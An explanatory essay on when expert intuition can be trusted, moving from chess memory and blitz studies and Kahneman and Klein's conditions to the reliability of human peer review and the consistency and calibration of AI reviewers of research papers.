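In the 1940s, the Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot studied how players of different strengths choose their moves. Chase and Simon report in *Perception in Chess* (1973) that he found masters considered no more moves than weaker players, but masters quickly came up with good ones, while weaker players spent a lot of time on the consequences of bad ones. According to Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (2003), de Groot remarked that Max Euwe, a world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

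De Groot also showed players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Exeter Chess Club's *Chess and Psychology* reports scores of 93% for Euwe and de Groot, 68% for an expert below master level and 51% for a club player. These scores come from only four people, including de Groot, who ran the experiment.

Chase and Simon repeated the test with a master, a good club player and a beginner. Each looked for five seconds at a position from the middle of a real game, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board. The master put about 16 pieces back correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. The master's advantage disappeared, so it had not come simply from a better memory.

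Chase and Simon proposed that masters remember pieces in groups, which they called chunks. People can hold only about five items in short-term memory, so a master who remembers 20 pieces must be storing them in groups of four or five, much as a reader remembers words rather than letters. To find where each chunk ended, Chase and Simon timed the pauses as players put the pieces down. They also had players copy a position that stayed in view, assuming that a player takes in one chunk per glance. Players usually placed pieces from the same chunk within two seconds of each other.

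The master recognised four of nine extra positions from published games, but remembered them only slightly better than the other five (83% against 79%). Familiarity with patterns that occur in many games apparently helped, rather than knowledge of a particular game. On this theory, a familiar pattern also brings a promising move to mind, which would explain how masters find good moves so quickly.

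Chess experts remember random boards slightly better than weaker players do, although textbooks took up the finding that they have no advantage. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments and found that the strongest group remembered more than the weakest in 12 of them. If skill made no difference, a result that lopsided would occur less than 0.2% of the time. The exception was Chase and Simon's own experiment, which had three players. For every 400 rating points, players recall roughly one extra piece on random boards, compared with about five on real positions.

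This correction supports the theory, because a random board will sometimes contain a familiar pattern by luck, and someone who knows more patterns will notice more of them. In Gobet and Simon's computer simulation, recall of random boards also improved as the program learned more chunks. They also checked whether masters were just guessing more often, and found that masters did not place more pieces on wrong squares.

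Remembering a position is different from judging it, so to find out how good fast judgments are, researchers have to look at how well people play with little time.

### How much of chess skill is fast?

Blitz chess games last only a few minutes, which leaves players little time to calculate. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, compared players' results in blitz tournaments with their ratings from slow games. Blitz results accounted for up to 81% of the variance in ratings, although players had less than 5% of the normal time. *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* reports a range of 64% to 81% across his tournaments, which corresponds to correlations of 0.8 to 0.9.

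Burns concluded that fast processes account for most of the differences in skill. But the correlation between performance in blitz and in slow games would be just as high if blitz made everybody play 300 rating points worse. Players also do some calculating in blitz, and those who calculate well in slow games may also calculate well quickly.

Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, found that the skill gap between two players predicted the result less well as the time limit got shorter, both in games on an online server and in world championship matches. So anyone who used the same forecast for slow and fast games would be overconfident about the favourite in the fast ones. Burns had also found that speed narrows the gap between players, but thought this mattered less for strong players. Van Harreveld and colleagues conclude instead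 that slow thinking is at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

Another approach is to count mistakes. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst had an engine search grandmasters' games for blunders, which they mostly defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the best one. The grandmasters made 5.02 blunders per 1,000 moves in classical games, with about three minutes per move, and 6.85 in rapid games, with less than thirty seconds. Chabris and Hearst call this a substantial loss. Gobet replies that players had less than a sixth of the time and made only 36% more blunders, as one would expect if they relied mostly on recognition. In games of 40 moves, these rates amount to one blunder every five classical games and one every three or four rapid games.

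Both readings are reasonable, and Gobet points out that we can't tell from the numbers which is right without a comparison with weaker players. He also notes that top players lose more often through small errors that add up, which this method misses, than through blunders. Looking ahead and recognising patterns are also hard to separate. A player who imagines a position three moves ahead may recognise a pattern in it that suggests what to look at next.

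Garry Kasparov's exhibition matches give some support to Gobet's side. Kasparov played four to eight strong players at once, so he had little time for each board. Gobet and Simon found in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* that he played only slightly below his usual level. Gobet later put his median performance at a rating of 2682, well within grandmaster range.

An older experiment suggests that even in chess, experts' grades for individual moves can miss a difference that game results would make obvious. It compared three masters with three club players, and the masters' moves seemed not to get worse under time pressure. But human experts had graded the moves by eye, and even in slow games their grades did not distinguish the masters from the club players, whom the masters should have beaten almost every time. With only six players, this could be chance.

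*Intuition in chess* describes a study by Moxley and colleagues, who let players think about a position for five minutes and compared their first idea with their final choice. Stronger players had better first ideas, but in complex positions players at all levels tended to improve on them. The first ideas may not have been snap judgments, however, because players usually spend a couple of minutes familiarizing themselves with the position before they suggest a move.

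In more recent experiments, players have to give their first move within seconds. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022), Medvegy and colleagues found that players' first ideas were on average better than their second, and their second better than their third. Extra time helped most players, but not the grandmasters. In *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent* (2026), Raab, Klenk and colleagues repeated the experiment with 92 mostly weaker players. Each player had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to list alternatives and four minutes to decide. The first idea was not significantly better than the later ones, and players stuck with it only 37% of the time.

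Both experiments used the same four positions, so the details of their results may not be reliable. But if the pattern is real, club players are making a mistake when they trust their first idea as much as grandmasters trust theirs. Players seem to have some sense of when to keep thinking. Russek and colleagues (2025) found that they spend longer on a move when further calculation would improve it more.

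### The two conditions

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein have worked out when this kind of intuition deserves trust. Kahneman was known for showing how often experts go wrong, and Klein for showing how often they get things right. As a young man in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Feedback from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidates. Klein studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if they saw no problem.

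Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree when they wrote *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they agree about nearly everything that matters. Both accept Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is just recognition, in which something in the situation reminds the expert of something stored in memory. This means people can develop skilled intuition only under two conditions.

The first condition is a regular environment, in which certain cues reliably go with particular outcomes. The expert needn't be able to name the cues. Nurses in one intensive care unit could tell that a newborn was developing an infection before blood tests showed it, but at first couldn't explain how. By asking them about specific cases, researchers found a set of real signs, some of them new to the medical literature. Stock prices don't offer such reliable cues, because if public information reliably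 showed that a share was about to rise, people would already have bought it. A regular environment can still involve a lot of chance. In poker, for example, good players lose many hands, but good bets pay off over time.

The other condition is a chance to learn the cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Kahneman and Klein cite estimates that chess masters know 50,000 to 100,000 patterns and need about 10,000 hours to learn them. Most skills take far less practice. For example, a child can learn to tell dogs from cats after seeing a few of each.

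Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who thought he could sense which patients were about to get typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and didn't wash his hands between patients. His predictions came true because he was spreading the disease. A reviewer whose low scores kept papers from being read could likewise take their obscurity as proof that the scores were right.

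Kahneman and Klein warn that people can't tell from their own confidence whether these conditions hold, because a skilled intuition and a bad guess can feel the same. Confidence often depends on how well the evidence fits together, so people become too confident when several weak pieces of evidence are redundant. Suppose a reviewer is impressed by a paper's famous author, handsome figures and assured writing. All three may reflect the same large laboratory budget, in which case they are little better than one piece of evidence. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend ignoring the expert's confidence and asking whether the environment is regular and whether the expert has had a chance to learn it.

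They make a partial exception for fields with standard methods, clear feedback and real consequences for mistakes. Weather forecasters and engineers, for example, often refuse to give opinions outside their own area. This suggests that people can learn where their skill ends, but they learn it in much the same way as they learn the skill itself.

### Which professions develop expertise?

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that psychologists disagreed about experts because they had studied different professions. Those who thought poorly of experts had mostly looked at people like clinical psychologists, and those who admired them at people like physicists. According to Kahneman and Klein's summary of his review, he found real expertise in chess masters, astronomers, test pilots, mathematicians, accountants, livestock judges and grain inspectors, among others. He found poor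 performance in stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and college admissions officers. The successful professions tended to have more predictable outcomes, better feedback, and objects that stay the same while the expert examines them. These features often occur together, so the comparison can't show which matters most.

Livestock judges and grain inspectors grade quality for a living, so grading itself doesn't rule out expertise. But an admissions officer has to predict what someone will achieve years later, and a reviewer who tries to predict a paper's influence has a similar problem.

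Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both of Shanteau's lists. Auditors can be good at judging solid figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think that this kind of uneven skill is the rule, and that it leads to overconfidence, because experts who are often right about one thing come to trust themselves about another. This is a good reason to apply the two conditions to particular judgments and not to whole professions:

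| Judgment | Are there regular cues? | Is there prompt, clear feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a chess move | Yes. The rules never change and patterns recur | Yes. An engine can check a move in seconds |
| Grading wine | Yes for many faults, doubtful for overall merit | The label can confirm the grape, but nothing comparable confirms a grade |
| Authenticating art | Often, because painters have habits, though forgers copy them | Rarely, and sometimes only after decades |
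| Reviewing a research paper | Yes for many errors, weaker for future importance | Usually slow and noisy |
| Reviewing a code change | Yes for many bugs, less clear for good design | Quick if a test fails, slow if the design causes trouble later |

Only chess clearly meets both conditions. Wine grades have low reliability, as we would expect if judges never find out whether a grade was right. Art authentication falls short mainly on feedback, which can also mislead, as when experts compared new "Vermeers" with the forged *Emmaus*. In principle, though, people can learn to spot fakes by eye. *When should I trust my gut?* (2012) tested people on designer handbags, where the experimenters could know which ones were genuine. Intuition did better relative to careful analysis among people who knew a lot about handbags than among those who knew little.

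An organisation can provide better feedback. A journal, for instance, could tell reviewers which of the errors they reported turned out to be real. An environment with no reliable cues is much harder to fix. Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, in which highly educated experts predicted distant events no better than ordinary newspaper readers, and conclude that the task was impossible.

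When cues exist but are weak, a simple formula often beats the expert. In a meta-analysis of 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein cite, formulas did better in 63, experts did better in 8, and there was no difference in the other 65. The main advantage of a formula is that it weighs the cues the same way every time, which experts don't do. Lewis Goldberg showed this with 29 clinicians who diagnosed 861 patients from personality test results. For each clinician, he fitted an equation that predicted the clinician's own diagnoses from the test scores. On new cases, the equations were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated.

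A model trained to imitate a human reviewer could therefore judge papers better than the reviewer does, but it would keep any consistent bias the reviewer has.

### Chess without looking ahead

Machine learning has provided a strong test of the idea that chess skill can consist of recognition. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a network that judges a position without searching through future moves. The Google DeepMind researchers had the chess engine Stockfish 16 evaluate every legal move in 530 million positions from 10 million online games, then trained networks to predict those 15 billion evaluations. To play, a network can rate each legal move and pick the one it rates highest. The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the website Lichess.

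The network's 2895 is not directly comparable with a grandmaster's official rating, because online ratings run higher than official ones. Raab and colleagues say that a strong player with an official rating of 2300 might have 2800 online in very fast games. But later networks support the main result. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a network from the open-source Leela project, which plays at grandmaster level without search. It learned by playing against itself, using search during training. A related network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) can recognise a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the stronger side can't break down, and finds the only move that reaches a draw.

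These networks show that a lot of calculation can be compressed into something like a first impression. But search still helps. Stockfish 17, which *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) calls the strongest engine of its time, uses search to look ahead.

Learning this kind of intuition can also take a lot of feedback. Stockfish's evaluations for the 2024 network would have taken a single processor 8,864 days, or about 24 years. Each one took only about a twentieth of a second, so the researchers could collect 15 billion of them. No existing engine can evaluate a research paper that quickly. A developer can train a reviewer on human verdicts or citations instead, but these are fewer and less trustworthy.

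*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people can learn chess concepts that a machine has found and they don't know. The machine was AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that had mastered chess by playing against itself, without human examples. The researchers developed a method for extracting concepts from the network that seemed to go beyond existing chess knowledge, and picked positions that illustrated each one. Four top grandmasters studied the concepts and got better at solving such positions.

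This is a first demonstration with only four players, and solving selected positions is not the same as winning more games. It does show that some of what a network has learned can be put in a form that experts can use. An editor who could learn what an AI reviewer has learned would not have to take its verdicts on trust. But chess players can test a new idea by playing it, and editors would have no equally quick way to test a new idea of what makes a paper good.

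### Judging beautiful puzzles

Even in chess, some questions of quality have no outside standard. Composers have long invented puzzles that people value for their beauty and surprise as well as their difficulty. An engine can check whether a puzzle's solution works, but its beauty is a matter of taste.

*Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) tries to measure some of these qualities so that an AI model can aim for them. To measure surprise, the researchers score how counter-intuitive a position is, using a weighted sum of statistics from an engine's search. A queen sacrifice, for example, might look terrible after a short search and winning after a long one. The researchers set the weights using positions already chosen as counter-intuitive, so the score depends on the taste of whoever chose them. For beauty, they wrote programs that detect themes chess writers admire. They cite work from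 2012 that combined 17 aesthetic elements into a score that agreed to some extent with experts' judgments.

*Evaluating In Silico Creativity* (2025) asked Amatzia Avni, an International Master for chess composition, and the grandmasters Jonathan Levitt and Matthew Sadler to review a booklet of AI-generated puzzles. They found things to admire, but rarely agreed about which puzzles were best. For example, Avni highlighted puzzles 2, 3 and 4, while Levitt's selections included 5 and 6. Avni and Levitt have both written books on creativity or beauty in chess that *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* used as sources for its themes, so even people who helped define the themes can disagree about the best examples.

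The best puzzles in a booklet may be nearly equally good, so the experts might have agreed more if they had rated every puzzle, including the dull ones. Surprise is easier to check than beauty because researchers can show a puzzle to strong players and count how many miss the key move.

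## How well do human experts judge research?

Developers usually test an AI reviewer by comparing its verdicts with those of human reviewers, and they often train it on human verdicts too. The quality of human judgment therefore limits both the test and the training. Human reviewers seldom find out whether a verdict was right, so by Kahneman and Klein's conditions, we have little reason to assume that reviewers judge well.

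### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice tested how much its decisions depend on who reads the paper. In 2014 the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees, as *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) describes. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger version of the experiment from 2021. In both years, reviewers did not know which papers had a second committee.

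| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, if committees chose at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| The same, if committees chose at random | 75% | 77.3% |

The figures for random choice assume that each committee independently accepts any paper with probability $p$. The probability that one accepts a paper and the other rejects it is then $2p(1-p)$. In 2021 $p$ was 0.227, which gives 35.1%. The real committees disagreed about a third less often.

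Because NeurIPS rejects most papers, the overall rate of agreement between committees is misleading. The two 2021 committees agreed on 77.0% of papers, but someone who rejected every paper unread would have agreed with a committee 77.3% of the time. So an AI reviewer that matches 77% of human decisions might be as good as a second committee, or it might be unable to tell good papers from bad ones.

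Many of the disagreements were about borderline papers. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the people in charge of each committee the other committee's reviews and got feedback on 99 of the 203 split decisions. In 48% of the responses, the people in charge said the paper could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in only 7% they thought the other committee was right. If we ignore splits where a committee had marked its decision as easy to change, the rate of disagreement falls from 23.0% to 16.0%.

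The committees agreed even less about the very best papers. One committee picked 29 of the duplicated papers for a talk or a special mention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Random choice would have produced an overlap of about one. The committees also considered how many people would be interested in a paper, which may be harder to agree on than quality.

Authors were bad at predicting whether their papers would be accepted. In a survey at the 2021 conference, the median author gave their paper a 70% chance of acceptance, but the conference accepted about 26% of submissions. Co-authors who ranked the same papers disagreed about a third of the time.

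The results for 2014 and 2021 are similar, although submissions grew more than fivefold in between. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) uses public review scores to estimate how often two ICLR committees would have disagreed between 2017 and 2025. The estimates are 20% to 25%, with no robust trend. They may be slightly low, because the method somewhat underestimated disagreement when Huang tested it against the 2021 experiment.

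### How much do individual reviewers agree?

Cohen's kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance. If $p_o$ is the observed rate of agreement and $p_e$ is the rate that chance would produce, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 0 if judges agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. For the 2021 committees it is (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649), or about 0.34.

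Individual reviewers agree less than committees do. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean kappa was 0.17 across the 26 results reported as kappas. Two reviewers who each recommend half of all manuscripts would agree on 50% of them by chance, and on 58.5% with a kappa of 0.17. For numerical ratings, the mean reliability of a single reviewer was 0.34, almost the same as the 0.33 at ICLR in 2025. Larger studies tended to find less agreement, which suggests that the average may be too high because small studies that found little agreement went unpublished.

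*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports a similar result for pairs of papers. Across 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two papers usually had different reviewers, so some of the disagreement comes from how harsh or generous those reviewers were rather than from different opinions about the work.

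Grant reviewers do no better. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Reliability ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 for a single review and from 0.50 to 0.65 for the average score. A funder would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability. However, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement among reviewers for a European Union research scheme.

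Hesselberg and colleagues found that subject specialists disagreed about 15% more than general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Specialists may notice problems that informed people can reasonably disagree about, or funders may have sent them the hardest applications. Replacing unusual reviewers wouldn't make reviewers agree much more, because stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3% of the variation in disagreement.

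Many people believe reviewers are better at recognising bad work than good work. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of grant reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. When two NeurIPS committees reviewed the same papers in 2021, one committee rejected 85% of the papers the other rejected but accepted only 49% of those the other accepted.

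But committees agree more on rejections than on acceptances whenever they reject most papers. Committees that chose at random would have agreed on 77% of each other's rejections and 23% of each other's acceptances. In both cases, the real committees' agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect. To find out whether reviewers are better at spotting bad work than good work, we need to compare their verdicts with something other than each other's verdicts.

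That comparison is difficult because peer review combines judging how important the work is, predicting whether its results will hold, and finding errors in it. Reviewers could be good at one of these tasks and poor at another.

### Judging importance

Cortes and Lawrence looked up the 2014 papers seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but not at identifying good ones.

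We should expect some of this difference, because accepted papers all have fairly high scores, and a narrower range of scores lowers correlations. If scores follow a bell curve and are related to citations in the same way throughout, a correlation of 0.22 among the bottom three quarters of papers implies one of about 0.15 among the top quarter. The observed correlation of 0.05 is lower than that, but its standard error is 0.05, so we can't be sure that reviewers have no ability to rank good papers.

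Reviewers also answered a question about whether a paper might have a major impact. For accepted papers, their answers correlated with citations at 0.16, and the two committees' answers correlated with each other at only 0.27. The reviewers' confidence in their own reviews predicted citations best, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suggest that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which also attract more citations. If so, an AI model trained on reviewers' confidence might learn to judge how clearly a paper is written instead of how likely the review is to be right.

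Averaging seems to bring out whatever signal reviewers' scores contain. In *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, Wang (2026) asked which of 10,625 rejected ICLR papers the conference should have accepted if it had more room. Papers with the highest average scores went on to get more citations than a random selection. Papers with one unusually enthusiastic reviewer did about as well as a random selection, once Wang adjusted for the average score. We would expect this if a lone enthusiast's extra points are mostly noise. But Wang could verify later citations for only about 70% of the rejected papers.

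Journals also show some skill but make large mistakes. Clancy's *What does peer review know?* describes research on about 30,000 submissions to four leading economics journals. Even among rejected papers, those with better reviews later got more citations, so publication in the journal can't fully explain why better-reviewed papers are cited more. But in a smaller study, three medical journals had rejected all 14 of the papers that were later cited most.

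Some reviewers may not be trying to predict influence. Clancy cites a study of reviews for the *American Sociological Review*, in which only about 20% of positive comments and 6% of negative ones focused on the choice of topic. Most comments were general impressions or concerned the soundness of the argument. It would be unfair to judge these reviewers by how well they forecast citations, and a developer can't assume that a model trained on their scores will learn to do so.

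The evidence about grants is more disputed. Clancy describes an analysis of more than 100,000 projects that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded between 1980 and 2008. Projects with better panel scores produced more publications, patents and citations, even when the applicants had similar records. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) re-analysed the 102,740 grants in the top 20 percentiles. Scores explained only about 1% of the variation in productivity. They distinguished grants with above-median citations from the rest with an AUROC of 0.54, where 0.50 is guessing. Of the grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

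The conclusions differ partly because Fang and colleagues left out the weaker applications, which panels may find easier to identify. They did this because the NIH now rarely funds anything below the 20th percentile. Clancy suggests the conclusions also differ because the original analysis in effect put citations on a logarithmic scale, while Fang and colleagues used raw counts, which a few huge successes can dominate. But that can't explain the AUROC, which depends only on whether a grant was above or below the median. Fang and colleagues also could not adjust citations for the year of the grant, which probably added noise.

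Both analyses could be right. A slight tendency for better scores to go with better outcomes is easy to detect across 100,000 grants, but is of little use in choosing between two strong applications. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* suggests that panels can identify the top 2% and the weak applications but cannot rank those in between, where the funding cutoff usually falls. It adds that success at the very top may partly reflect fame, since well-known scientists attract citations anyway.

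An applicant's record may predict their later output better than a review panel does. *Supporting grant reviewers through the scientometric ranking of applicants* analysed 42,905 reviews and found that scores had a minimal correlation with how much applicants went on to publish, and that their earlier publications and citations were the strongest predictors. This finding is less useful if the aim is to find important work, because people who publish a lot tend to keep doing so whatever the merit of the new project.

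Most of these studies are also limited because funders see outcomes only for the projects they fund. The 2009 US economic stimulus paid for some NIH projects that would not normally have been funded. Clancy reports that 4% of them produced a paper among the 5% most cited, compared with 7% of normally funded projects. But Wang cites a study of one NIH institute that found no clear difference in citations per dollar. Panels seem to have some ability to pick better projects, but the ones they reject are often nearly as good.

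Experts have even less information when they judge an idea before anyone has carried it out. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, gave 48 editors and editorial board members short descriptions of management research, without methods or results, and asked them to guess which of four journal tiers had published each one. Their majority vote was right 41.6% of the time, against 25% for random guessing. Agreement was low in the panels of both experts and junior researchers, with a kappa of only 0.03 to 0.05. Kappa treats a near miss as a complete disagreement, so it may exaggerate how far apart they were, but agreement this low makes any one editor's opinion a poor guide.

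Experts' opinion of an idea can change once someone carries it out. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, found that experts in language processing rated ideas from an AI model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same researchers recruited 43 experts to carry out randomly assigned ideas from both groups. Each expert spent more than 100 hours and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. Scores for the AI model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, including on novelty and overall quality. The AI model's lead disappeared, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

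The later scores are still only opinions, and they depend partly on how well each expert carried out the project. But if ratings of ideas don't even predict how experts will rate the finished projects, a model trained on those ratings could learn to prefer ideas that merely sound good.

### Predicting whether a result will hold

Replication tests experts' judgment better, because somebody repeats the study and gets a result. Researchers have often used prediction markets to collect forecasts beforehand. Traders buy and sell a contract that pays, say, $1 if a finding replicates, so a price of 70 cents amounts to a 70% forecast.

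*Predicting replicability* (Gordon et al., 2021) combined four projects in which researchers had used prediction markets and surveys to forecast whether 103 findings, mostly from psychology and economics, would replicate. About half of them did. The markets were right 73% of the time, if we count any price above 50 cents as a prediction of success. Market prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, and average survey answers had a correlation of 0.56, so the forecasters' success didn't depend much on trading.

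This is the best evidence of skill in any of the three tasks, because the forecasters gave probabilities and the outcomes came from new data rather than other people's opinions. But the forecasts combined the views of many volunteers, so they show less about how well one reviewer would do alone. Some of the skill may also be simple, since findings with weaker statistical evidence in the original paper were less likely to replicate, and a formula could use that information too.

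The forecasters' calibration was less impressive than their ability to tell which findings would replicate. In the psychology project, the average price implied that about 55% of the findings would replicate, and 39% did. In economics the figures were 75% and 61%, although with only 18 studies this gap could be due to chance. For 21 experiments published in *Nature* and *Science*, the average forecast was 63% and the actual rate was 62%.

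Newer projects show how much the base rate can vary. SCORE, a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, replicated about half of the 164 social-science papers it tested. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2025) repeated dozens of biomedical experiments, and between 15% and 45% replicated, depending on the criterion for success. Someone who had learned to expect a 60% success rate from the *Nature* and *Science* experiments would be overconfident about the Brazilian ones.

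### Finding errors

Reviewers miss most errors. In an experiment at the *British Medical Journal*, Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) inserted eight weaknesses into a paper and sent it to reviewers, who found two on average.

The criticisms reviewers make are often useful, but not always. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had 45 scientists assess 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. Even for the best human reviewer of each paper, only 48.2% of criticisms were correct, significant and backed by enough evidence. The rest were not necessarily wrong, since a correct criticism could fail for being minor or lacking enough evidence. The journals later published all of these papers, so the papers may have had fewer serious errors to find than a typical submission.

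Low agreement is less of a problem for the points reviewers raise than for their verdicts. Kim and colleagues found that a second human reviewer raised only about 26% of the first one's points. If the two reviewers correctly identify different errors, an editor benefits from having both reviews. If each reviewer independently finds a quarter of the errors in a paper, three reviewers together would find about 58% of them (1 − 0.75³). Some errors are harder to spot than others, so the real gain would be smaller.

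To get this benefit, an editor has to check the criticisms instead of averaging the scores. In some of the split decisions at NeurIPS, one committee found an incorrect proof or a flaw in the method that the other missed. If three reviewers give a paper 8 out of 10 and a fourth gives it 2 because the main proof is wrong, the average is 6.5, a decent score. Anyone who can confirm the error should ignore the average.

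## How consistent and accurate are AI reviewers of research?

An AI model has no memory of an earlier review unless someone supplies it, so researchers can give it the same paper twice without disguising anything. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) did this with 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027. They ran the reviews in October and November 2026, while the papers were still under consideration.

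They tested six AI reviewers. Five were language models: Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, and Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. The sixth, Jev, is a decision model, which gives a probability for each possible answer to a question and writes no text. All six filled in a shortened ICLR form, whose overall rating can be 0 (strong reject), 2, 4, 6 (weak accept), 8 or 10 (strong accept). The language models sometimes gave only ratings and sometimes wrote a review first.

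Each paper came in several versions that differed only in a statement about how the authors had used AI. The reviewers rated each version twice, producing 23,652 reviews at about six cents each. The language models ran with little reasoning, so they may be capable of better results.

### Reviewing the same paper twice

Jev and Sonnet were the most consistent. Jev's two ratings of a paper differed 5% of the time, and Sonnet's differed 6% of the time when it gave only ratings. In the other settings, the two ratings differed between 10% and 38% of the time.

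A low rate of disagreement can be misleading if a reviewer gives nearly every paper the same rating. Sonnet rated 17% of the papers "weak accept" or higher. If it had used only one high and one low rating and assigned them at random in that proportion, two reviews of a paper would have differed 28% of the time (2 × 0.17 × 0.83). They actually differed 6% of the time, so Sonnet does seem to respond to each paper consistently.

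An older model, GPT-4o-mini, did worse. Huang and Zhou had it rate the abstracts of 11,513 ICLR submissions three times each, and a single rating had a reliability of 0.42, compared with an average of 0.50 for wine judges. At that reliability, a single rating can't correlate more than about 0.65 with any other measure.

In Leysen and colleagues' experiment, different models often disagreed about which papers were better. The rank correlation between two models' ratings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. A conference that switched models could therefore get a very different ranking, even if each model's own ratings were consistent.

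### Generous and strict reviewers

The models also differed greatly in how many papers they would accept:

| Reviewer | Average rating | Rated "weak accept" or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 8.43 | 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 8.08 | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.73 | 99% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6.60 | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 4.29 | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.95 | 7% |

ICLR accepted 27.4% of submissions in 2026. If it accepts the same share of these 150 papers, about 41 will get in. Jev gave about 148 of them at least a weak accept, so an editor who took each of those ratings as a prediction of acceptance would be wrong at least 107 times, or more than 70% of the time. Haiku recommended only about 10 papers, so it would miss at least 30 of the 41. Jev almost always repeats its ratings, and asking either model again would mostly produce the same mistakes.

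A rating isn't a stated probability, and nobody had told the models what share of papers ICLR accepts. A conference could ignore the labels and accept each model's top 27.4% of papers. A similar correction made Reviewer C as good as Reviewer B in the section on measurement, but it works only if the model ranks the papers well.

Huang and Zhou tried a correction of this kind on GPT-4o-mini. Human reviewers had given 59.5% of the papers an average score below 6, but the model scored only 0.5% of those papers below 6. When Huang and Zhou moved the cutoff so that the model rejected 59.5% of all papers, its agreement with the human scores rose from a kappa of 0.004 to 0.11. The kappa between one human reviewer and the average of the others was 0.34. The new cutoff made up for the model's high scores, but the model still ranked papers poorly, and its decisions were correct less often than rejecting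 every paper would have been.

Newer models that read whole papers seem to rank them better. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) gave 300 ICLR 2026 papers to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. ICLR had accepted a third of the papers as talks and a third as posters, and had rejected the rest. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, with median ratings of 6 against 4 for GPT and Claude and 8 against 6 for Gemini. But none could distinguish the talks from the posters.

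Human ratings did distinguish them, with medians of 6.5 and 5.3, but the conference had used those ratings to help choose the talks. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers separately, they hardly agreed on which deserved special attention. So the models' failure may partly reflect how arbitrary the choice of talks is.

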